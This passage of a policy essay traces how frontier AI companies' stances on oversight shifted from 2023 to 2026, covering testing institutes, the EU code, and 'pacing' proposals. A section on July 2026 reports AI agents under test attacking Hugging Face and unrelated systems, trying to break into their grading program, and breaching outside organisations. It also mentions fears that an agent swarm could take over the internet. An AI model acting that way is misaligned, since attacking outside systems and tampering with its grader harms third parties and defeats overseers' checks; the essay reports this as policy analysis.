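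The two requests are compatible if companies can be required to have a model tested without needing a licence to release it. OpenAI's proposal would require a company to submit its model for testing, but the company could apparently still release it whatever CAISI found.

A compulsory test without a veto would still be a large improvement on a voluntary one. If a company released a model despite a written warning from officials, that warning could matter a great deal in a later lawsuit. The test would be much stronger if the warning became public. The Decoder points out that mandatory tests would also suit OpenAI commercially, since they favour well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI probably had both safety and commercial motives.

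### The White House accord and another new name

On 29 September 2026 Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives included Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the lunch beforehand, but *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) doesn't list him as a signatory.

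The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and after release, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unauthorised access to technical systems. Each would have an internal monitoring team, hire outside assessors, and set up an independent committee of its board to receive their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

The board committee is the most useful of these measures, because it gives someone inside the company a reason to follow up on a bad report. But the company still hires the assessors, and the reported terms give government testers no role. The accord is voluntary, and although Trump's side called it "morally binding", that has no legal effect. Amodei said that by working with the president, the industry could "win safely".

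Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the new term covers the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Soon afterwards he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches.

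CAISI then got its second new name in 18 months. By November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reporting to the White House could give the testers more influence over decisions, but it also makes it easier for political staff to change or bury a result.

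### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing is quick to set up. The US institute reached agreements with two leading companies within a year of its founding, while Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law three years after Altman asked for licences. Officials can also change the tests whenever models change, without waiting for legislators.

Voluntary testing may also produce more candour. Developers often hand over versions without safeguards, which are the most dangerous versions they have and would do the most damage if leaked. A company might share less with an office that could fine it. But compulsion can also produce disclosure, as long as the regulator can tell when something is missing. Drug companies, for example, give regulators full trial results, including bad ones, because they can't sell a drug otherwise.

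Companies also gain access to expertise they can't hire. Only a few government scientists may know exactly which details of a nuclear weapon design are secret, so a developer can't check alone whether its model reveals them. This is a strong argument for government testing, but a compulsory test could use the same scientists.

The strongest argument for voluntary tests is that they build skills a law would later need. In 2023, a legal duty to submit models would have sent them to institutes that barely existed. By 2026, after dozens of evaluations, this argument had become weaker for Britain, but it still had some force in the United States, mainly because Congress and the administration had left CAISI so small.

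### What the testers cannot do

The institutes can't make a company take part in testing. TIME reported that the British institute got access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release in March 2025, although Google had promised at the Bletchley and Seoul summits to cooperate on testing. Google broke no law, and the only consequence it faced was a critical letter from 60 British politicians.

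The institutes can't delay a release either, though other officials sometimes can. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to Trump. So American companies faced something like a licensing system, but without a published threshold or a required test. A company that dislikes licences should probably dislike this even more, because it can't know in advance what would satisfy the government.

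Testers may not be able to publish their findings. The agreements protect companies' secrets, the administration has limited what CAISI releases, and the threshold under the June order is classified. If a company releases a model and doesn't mention testing, outsiders have no reliable way to learn whether the government tested it or what the testers found.

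## Why the message changed, and why it changed less at some companies

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI went from asking for licences and an international inspector to asking for voluntary tests and relief from state laws. Over the same period, Anthropic's requests grew somewhat stronger, from better tests to a transparency law, while Meta kept opposing most frontier regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind kept calling for international rules while DeepMind's parent company lobbied for much less. Any explanation has to account for the companies that barely moved as well as for OpenAI, which moved most.

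Some companies changed their message less than others partly because they started from different positions. OpenAI had asked for more oversight than anyone else in 2023, so it had the most to withdraw. Anthropic had not asked for an international inspector and Meta had not supported licensing, so neither had much to withdraw.

The table lists five possible causes for the rest of the change and what we would expect to see if each were true. Several could be true at once.

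| Explanation | When the shift should have come | Who should have shifted most |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adapted to the Trump administration | After November 2024, or a little earlier if they expected him to win | Companies that need a lot from the federal government |
| Chinese progress changed their minds | After Chinese models came closer to American ones | All American companies, about equally |
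| Money made rules more expensive | Gradually, as spending on data centres grew | Companies that depend most on outside investors |
| The 2023 calls were never meant to bind soon | No real shift until AI became much more capable | Companies that had asked only for rules on future systems |
| Companies came to doubt that an international body could work | After diplomatic failures such as Paris | Companies that had asked for such a body |

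### Before and after the election

OpenAI's shift began under President Biden, with Altman's July 2024 op-ed and the company's opposition to California's SB 1047 a month later. So OpenAI was not following the administration then in office, though it could have been preparing for the next one.

The clearest rejections came after the election. OpenAI asked for a "purely voluntary" arrangement in March 2025, and in May Altman called government approval before release "disastrous". Tech Brew (2025) noted that he was speaking in the same building where he had endorsed licences two years earlier, but "with another political party in power".

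Other companies also made changes and donations after November 2024 that are hard to explain without the election. Meta replaced its head of global affairs, the former British politician Nick Clegg, with Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had worked for George W. Bush. Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman personally gave the same amount. Meta had already disliked frontier regulation before the election, but it became much louder about it afterward.

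The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the technology industry, says companies spent 2023 insisting that they were "pro-regulation", and that the apparent consensus on guardrails fell away once power shifted towards deregulation. This explanation fits the tone of 2025 well, but it doesn't account for OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, or for the position of Anthropic, which faced the same administration and still asked for compulsory tests if there was evidence of critical risk.

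### What Altman said, and what his critics thought

At the hearing in May 2025, Altman told Senator Brian Schatz that what he had learned since 2023 had made him worry more about rules going too far. He still wanted some policy, and compared AI to air travel, where passengers want to trust that someone has done the safety testing.

AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded that exchange in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a summary that is otherwise mostly satirical paraphrase. In his version, Altman also complained that OpenAI's releases in the EU take longer. If that was one of the things Altman had learned, his change of mind was at least partly sincere. By 2025 he had watched the EU finish writing its AI Act and California nearly pass a strict law, which he had not yet seen in 2023. But he didn't tell Schatz which experience had changed his mind, so nobody can check his account.

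Mowshowitz saw a "pivot to jingoism". He also quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose main guess was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Mowshowitz expected the mood in Congress to change quickly again, and it did within about a year.

Gary Marcus was harsher. He had sat beside Altman at the 2023 hearing, where Altman supported his ideas about international governance. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (May 2025), Marcus wrote that he had believed Altman then but probably shouldn't have, because Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room". As evidence, he said that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for rules, and that Altman had told senators he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning an indirect stake through the investment firm Y Combinator.

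Marcus is not neutral, since he has criticised OpenAI for years and wanted the regulation that Altman abandoned. But the 2025 hearing partly supports him. Altman told a Republican who feared European rules that prior approval would be disastrous, and told a Democrat who feared having no rules that some policy was good. The two answers are compatible, but each was the one its questioner was likely to prefer.

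The desire to please an audience is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. The bill had large majorities in the legislature, so an executive who only wanted to please his audience could have stayed quiet.

### What delay costs

Money had started to matter well before the election. In early 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chip factories, and in a July op-ed he called for many more data centres and power plants. On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. By October, OpenAI had told the White House science office that six sites brought planned capacity to nearly seven gigawatts, with over $400 billion to be invested in the next three years.

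Investment on this scale makes it more expensive to comply with a rule that delays a launch. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres that lose their value over five years, the data centres lose $20 billion in value a year, or about $1.7 billion a month, whether or not the company has a new model to sell. A month's delay wouldn't waste all of that, because the company can still use the chips for older models and research. But wasting even a tenth would cost about $170 million, while the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

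A company in this position would be expected to fight any rule that can delay a launch and care much less about rules that require it to publish documents. OpenAI has mostly behaved that way since 2025. It called prior approval disastrous, accepted SB 53 once California had passed it, and in June 2026 wanted mandatory tests without a requirement to wait for permission. SB 1047 fits this pattern less well because it didn't require approval either, though the threat of lawsuits over catastrophic harm could have made a company hesitate to launch.

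Government contracts probably mattered less. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Each contract was worth at most 0.05% of the investment OpenAI had announced, and the four companies took quite different positions on regulation despite having the same contract.

Pressure from investors can't explain all the differences either. Anthropic also needed outside money, and in November 2025, two months after endorsing SB 53, it announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres. It sells mainly to businesses, which may pay more for a supplier with a reputation for caution. So financial pressure could push Anthropic towards transparency laws and OpenAI away from licences. Because this explanation fits both outcomes, it is hard to refute, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

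### Anthropic's revised promise

Competition also changed Anthropic's own commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of a model if it didn't have adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change and the reason for it in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

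A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while four others continue, the world gets nearly the same dangerous systems at nearly the same time, and the careful company loses its influence over how people build them. But if every company paused only when it had a lead, none would pause in a close race, when people are most likely to cut corners. Meta's framework, which judges a model partly by what rival models can do, has a similar weakness.

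Nobody in government had asked Anthropic to weaken its policy in this way, and the promise was voluntary, so there was no law to lobby against. The change is therefore good evidence that competition alone can weaken a safety commitment, even at the company whose public message had changed least.

It is much weaker evidence about why a company would oppose regulation. If stopping alone is pointless, a rule that stops everyone becomes more valuable. Anthropic seems to have drawn that conclusion, because in the same month it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. OpenAI faced the same competitors in 2025 but asked for fewer common rules, so competition between American companies can't explain the difference. OpenAI would need a further reason, such as a belief that the rules wouldn't bind its Chinese rivals or would burden it more than others.

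### Who signed the EU's code of practice

In the summer of 2025 the European Union gave all six companies the same choice within a few weeks, which makes it unusually easy to compare them. Thirteen independent experts had drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it on 10 July. The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency**, with a standard form for documenting a model;
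- **Copyright**, on how companies respect it when they collect training data;
- **Safety and security**, which covers only the most advanced models and the severe risks they might pose.

Signing the code was voluntary, but the AI Act was mandatory, and its duties for these models applied from 2 August. Signatories could show that they met the Act by following the code. According to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), companies that refused would have to prove compliance in some other way and could expect more inspections. The Commission can eventually fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Because the Commission acts for 27 countries, its enforcement of the Act was the closest thing to binding international oversight that any of the companies faced.

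OpenAI announced early that it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice, on condition that the AI Board approved the text. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* combined the announcement with a plan to sell more to European governments and businesses, and noted that EU countries were among OpenAI's largest markets for subscribers. OpenAI later described itself as the first American company to sign, and still mentions this when it writes about Europe.

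Anthropic was the most positive about the code, writing that it would advance transparency, safety and accountability, and that the required safety frameworks would build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It also wanted the rules to stay flexible, because developers were still working out how to assess many of the risks.

Google signed with reservations, writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it hoped the code would help Europeans get good AI tools quickly but remained concerned that the AI Act and the code could slow Europe down. Before Microsoft signed, Brad Smith said in an interview reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed direct contact with the EU's AI Office.

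xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far, as reported by Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. Kroet reported that he also shared some European businesses' fear that it would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe.

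About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists no major Chinese developer among the signatories. This slightly supports the complaint that Chinese companies avoid rules that American ones accept. But the EU AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, whether or not it signs the code.

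These decisions help show how far the companies were following Washington. The Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Five of the six still accepted the safety chapter, so they were willing to disappoint the administration when a foreign law gave them a good reason. Meta's refusal was what the administration wanted, but Kaplan had announced it in February, and it fits Meta's long opposition to rules that would restrict open models.

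The signatures are much weaker evidence of whether companies wanted oversight, because the law already applied to them and signing made it easier to comply. A company could sign in July and lobby against similar duties in California in August without contradicting itself. OpenAI came close to doing this when it cited its signature to Newsom as a reason to exempt it from state rules.

xAI's choice is more revealing about costs. Its objections were to copyright and the other requirements, and the safety chapter, the strictest in principle, was the one it accepted. Musk had called for regulation in 2023 and supported SB 1047, so this may reflect his beliefs. It may also show that in 2025 the safety rules asked for little that would slow a company down, while copyright rules could limit the data it trained on.

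### Hassabis's continued support for international rules

Hassabis kept asking for international cooperation even though he doubted it would work. At the Paris summit in February 2025 he told Axios that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". He pointed to climate change as a bad sign. He had no specific plan, but thought that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part.

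In April 2025, Demis Hassabis told TIME that international standards and cooperation kept him up at night (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He wanted standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how they deploy them, because a system can spread around the world wherever it was built. In June he said that any meaningful regulation needed "some form of international cooperation", but that this looked difficult in the geopolitical situation at the time (AFP, 2025, *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*). He still held this view in April 2026, when he called for more coordination on safety and described it as "very hard with geopolitics as it is today" (Fortune, 2026).

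Hassabis lost confidence in diplomacy but kept asking for international oversight, so doubt alone is not enough to explain OpenAI's silence about an inspector in 2025.

But his message had also become vaguer. In October 2023 he had named three models for international bodies, including a possible AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In these interviews he asked for standards and cooperation without saying who should enforce them. Google's proposal for testing by companies' home governments would count as "some form of international cooperation", so he and Google's lobbyists may have disagreed less than it seems.

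Hassabis also changed his position on military uses of AI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the company's technology for military purposes. In 2025 Hassabis defended selling AI to governments and armies, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could assume that democratic values would win. He accepted competition between countries as a reason for these sales, but rejected it as a reason to give up on shared rules.

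Hassabis may have been able to speak more freely partly because he runs a research laboratory within Google and doesn't write the company's submissions to the White House. Altman and Amodei each lead their whole company, so a journalist or senator can treat anything they say as company policy. Google could let Hassabis talk about global standards in London while its Washington office asked the government to resist restrictive foreign rules.

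### OpenAI's account of November 2025

OpenAI explained its thinking about oversight more fully on 6 November 2025 in *AI progress and recommendations*, which described two views of AI. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and society can adapt to it with the usual laws. In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than anything people have dealt with before.

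OpenAI put the models of the time in the normal category. It wanted most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of existing AI to face minimal extra regulation, and certainly not "a 50-state patchwork". For superintelligence it wanted several other things:

- leading laboratories should agree on safety principles, share research about new risks and find ways to reduce the pressure to race;
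- they might adopt common standards for control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them;
- companies would probably need to work closely with the US executive branch and with agencies of several countries, such as the safety institutes, especially on bioterrorism and AI that improves itself;
- research on safety could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development".

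The company also wrote that the risks of superintelligence were "potentially catastrophic" and that nobody should deploy such a system without being able to control it.

In both 2023 and 2025, OpenAI exempted existing models, worried about superintelligence and thought that developers might have to slow down together, which supports the idea that the 2023 plan was always about the future. In May 2023 its leaders proposed an authority that could inspect companies and restrict deployment. In November 2025 the company wanted existing agencies to coordinate with each other, though none of them had such powers, and it doubted that "typical regulation" could do much about superintelligence. It still wanted companies to be accountable to public institutions but said that this might require a new approach.

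The timing is a problem for this defence. OpenAI thought the best systems were already closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and expected AI to make significant discoveries from 2028. Altman had said he expected AGI during Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. The IAEA began work in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. For an AI agency to be ready by January 2029 on the same schedule, someone would have had to propose it to governments by about July 2025.

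OpenAI wrote least about international oversight in early 2025, when Altman was predicting AGI within four years. If it had been silent only because superintelligence was far away, it should have called for the agency more insistently as its forecasts got shorter.

A company could answer that asking the Trump administration for an agency in 2025 would have been a waste of time. That may well be true, but it is a political reason, not one based on how capable AI was.

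### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Chinese progress is the weakest explanation for why the message first changed, because Altman's op-ed came six months before DeepSeek released R1. He may have known more about Chinese models in 2024 than the public did, but Anthropic was at least as worried about China as OpenAI was, and it still asked for more testing. Rivalry with China probably made it easier to argue against rules, whatever had first led a company to dislike them.

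The election can't have started OpenAI's shift, though it almost certainly made it larger. Doubts about international bodies can't explain the shift either. Those doubts should have led OpenAI to ask for a binding national law instead, but in March 2025 it asked for a voluntary programme.

The effects of money and of the new administration are much harder to tell apart. The federal government influenced permits, electricity supply, chip exports and the fate of state AI laws, all of which affected the value of OpenAI's data centres. OpenAI would have written much the same letter in March 2025 whether it cared only about its investment or only about pleasing Trump. Internal papers from the summer of 2024 might show which concern came first, but OpenAI hasn't published any.

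OpenAI's return to the subject in 2026 is a partial test of these explanations. By early June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki were calling for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder. Trump was still president, the companies were spending more than ever, and Chinese models were still months behind, but AI had clearly become more capable. This fits the idea that international oversight was a plan for the future.

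But the mood in Washington had also changed, because Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed federal officials that spring. A chief executive who had always believed in oversight for dangerous systems would have spoken up in June 2026, but so would one who was responding to the political mood. OpenAI could have made these motives easier to tell apart by naming in 2023 the capability at which its exemption would end.

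## The renewed calls for international coordination in 2026

Sam Altman again compared AI oversight to nuclear oversight on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI between countries, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He wanted that body to be able to respond quickly when circumstances changed.

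Altman's own reason for returning to the subject in his February speech was that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. The alarm in Washington over Claude Mythos Preview can't have prompted the speech, because Anthropic didn't announce that model until April. Altman also warned that centralising AI in "one company or country could lead to ruin", which was an odd remark given that his company had spent 2025 asking for an American-led bloc.

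But regulation was an easy thing to ask for in New Delhi. NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026) described it as the one point of consensus at the summit. Altman was also there to promote OpenAI's business, and hours earlier he had launched OpenAI for India, which included a plan for data centres with Tata Consultancy Services. Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) noted that a year earlier he had warned that tight rules could hold the United States back.

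The IAEA is also a poor model for a body that has to move fast. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. An AI agency that took four years would be ruling on models their developers had long since replaced. To act faster, it would need powers of its own, or governments would have to agree in advance what happens after a bad finding. By early June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki wanted more than coordination. They wanted an international body that could slow frontier development.

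Anthropic's position changed in June. Amodei wrote in an essay that month that the company had until then concentrated on transparency laws and chip controls. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now called transparency "no longer sufficient" and asked for the government to be able to intervene when a model posed significant risks. The company would accept the preemption of state safety laws only if the federal law replacing them was at least as strong as its own proposal. These requests were mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic called for international coordination a few weeks later.

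### The July break-ins and the employees' letter

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

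The break-ins hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but they exposed a gap in most earlier proposals, which focused on checking a model before its release. OpenAI's agents did their damage while the company was still testing them, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Several later proposals also cover training and internal use.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They asked the US government to support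 an international effort to build those tools.

Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed the letter. So did Pachocki and Mark Chen, the two most senior researchers at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent. A count on the evening of publication found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Together, these signatories made up about 4% of the people who listed those companies as employers on LinkedIn. The letter is therefore better evidence of leading researchers' views than of staff opinion in general.

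Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's endorsement was more cautious, since it expected the world to need to pace AI only "at some point in the future". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had also helped shape the wording. He added that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

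The signatories asked for help building the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter does not specify who would decide to slow down, what would trigger the decision or who would enforce it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct because it let people with different views of the risk sign.

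One signatory, Dean Ball, had helped write the AI Action Plan while at the White House in 2025 and now worked at OpenAI. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. He also thought the United States and China could begin without waiting for a global agreement. A negotiation between the two countries would be much smaller than the one Ho and colleagues had in mind in 2023.

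### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and argued that companies had to slow down now, for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) since roughly the summer. The Hugging Face attack had also made him worry that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

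Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. By pacing he meant that they should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, from an organisation such as METR, much the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
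2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them of its competitors. Amodei cited banking as a precedent because supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors are public officials whose agency can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds.

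Coordination between companies has a legal problem, because rivals who agree to delay better products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says he wanted an antitrust exemption. Coordination between companies to slow development is one of the clearest returns to the earlier plan, because OpenAI's leaders had suggested in 2023 that developers could agree to limit how fast capability grew each year.

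The proposed agreement with China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which Amodei thought unlikely. In between, he suggested a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express column objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were similarly hard to verify.

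Embedded evaluators would partly solve this, since they could tell the difference. But China would have to admit them too, and it would be very unlikely to accept American ones.

The column also discusses a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In the model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be and how sure they are that there is a prize. If both fear disaster enough, both pause, and if winning is worth almost anything to them, both race. In a third case, which the columnist thinks Amodei assumed, the leader pauses while the other country races to catch up. According to the column, the country behind stops racing in the model when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it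 gets fewer chips.

No one can predict what Beijing would do from an example with two imaginary countries. But the practical advice is to show China evidence about incidents like the July attack. This would take little effort and wouldn't require the United States to give up chip controls. The columnist counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data.

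Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them with the extra time. This is a reasonable argument against a pause, but a weaker one against setting up an international body in 2023, because such a body takes years to build and would have been useful by 2026.

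### How the other companies replied

Altman agreed the same weekend that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also let in embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* (2026) noted that his position put him at odds with President Trump. Altman had told senators in May 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous, and supporting pacing did not reverse that view, because pacing by agreement doesn't require a company to get a licence.

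Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he expected research to continue and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because self-improvement would continue if a laboratory used a powerful unreleased model to build the next one, and outsiders would know less about it.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal. Hassabis's position had changed the least among the company leaders, since he had been calling for international cooperation throughout 2025.

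Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, suggesting on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Collective rules look less necessary if a company can delay a model by itself, but a single delay doesn't show that Meta would do the same while a rival was about to overtake it. The employees' letter was about this pressure on companies not to delay.

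These replies fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. An agreed speed limit tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, which helps the leaders and hurts companies trying to catch up, such as Meta. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but these interests are a good reason for someone other than the two leading companies to set the limit.

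### The Security Council

On 22 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, OpenAI called on the United States to lead global work on technical standards (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026). OpenAI had held this position since its Economic Blueprint.

Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council the next day and urged countries to cooperate on AI, ABC News reported. When the Council first discussed AI in July 2023, Anthropic sent Jack Clark, who asked for better ways to test models. By 2026, Amodei, its chief executive, had a plan that included China.

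The UN Security Council would be the weak point of any AI inspectorate modeled on the IAEA, because the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions. If inspectors found that OpenAI or DeepSeek had broken the rules, that company's own government could block sanctions. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave the same two governments in charge, but both would at least have accepted its terms.

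### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump rejected the slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. JD Vance had raised a similar question in Paris about who benefits. Alberto attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi Jinping and quoted Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused the United States of trying to shut China out of AI governance.

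Amodei had given Chinese officials some grounds for this, because from their perspective he was asking China to accept second place. He wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, with tighter limits on chips and on copying American models. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes this part of the essay.

The two governments still agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, the White House announced after Xi's visit to Washington (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 26 September 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that they would also have a channel for warning each other about incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US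 ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. They were still setting up the warning channel.

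Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Although the two leaders discussed AI, neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by early December. On 11 November, Bessent was still describing the exchange of testing methods as a plan.

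A working warning channel could be very useful. If the July agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American operation, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But each government would decide what to tell the other, with no inspector to check, and the channel couldn't slow anyone down.

Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the same remarks he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. His government was therefore willing to talk to China about AI but refused the kind of binding rules those talks might produce.

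### The limits proposed in November

Companies kept asking for limits on AI. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they were, VOA reported. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", and he sounded more worried than Zuckerberg had in September.

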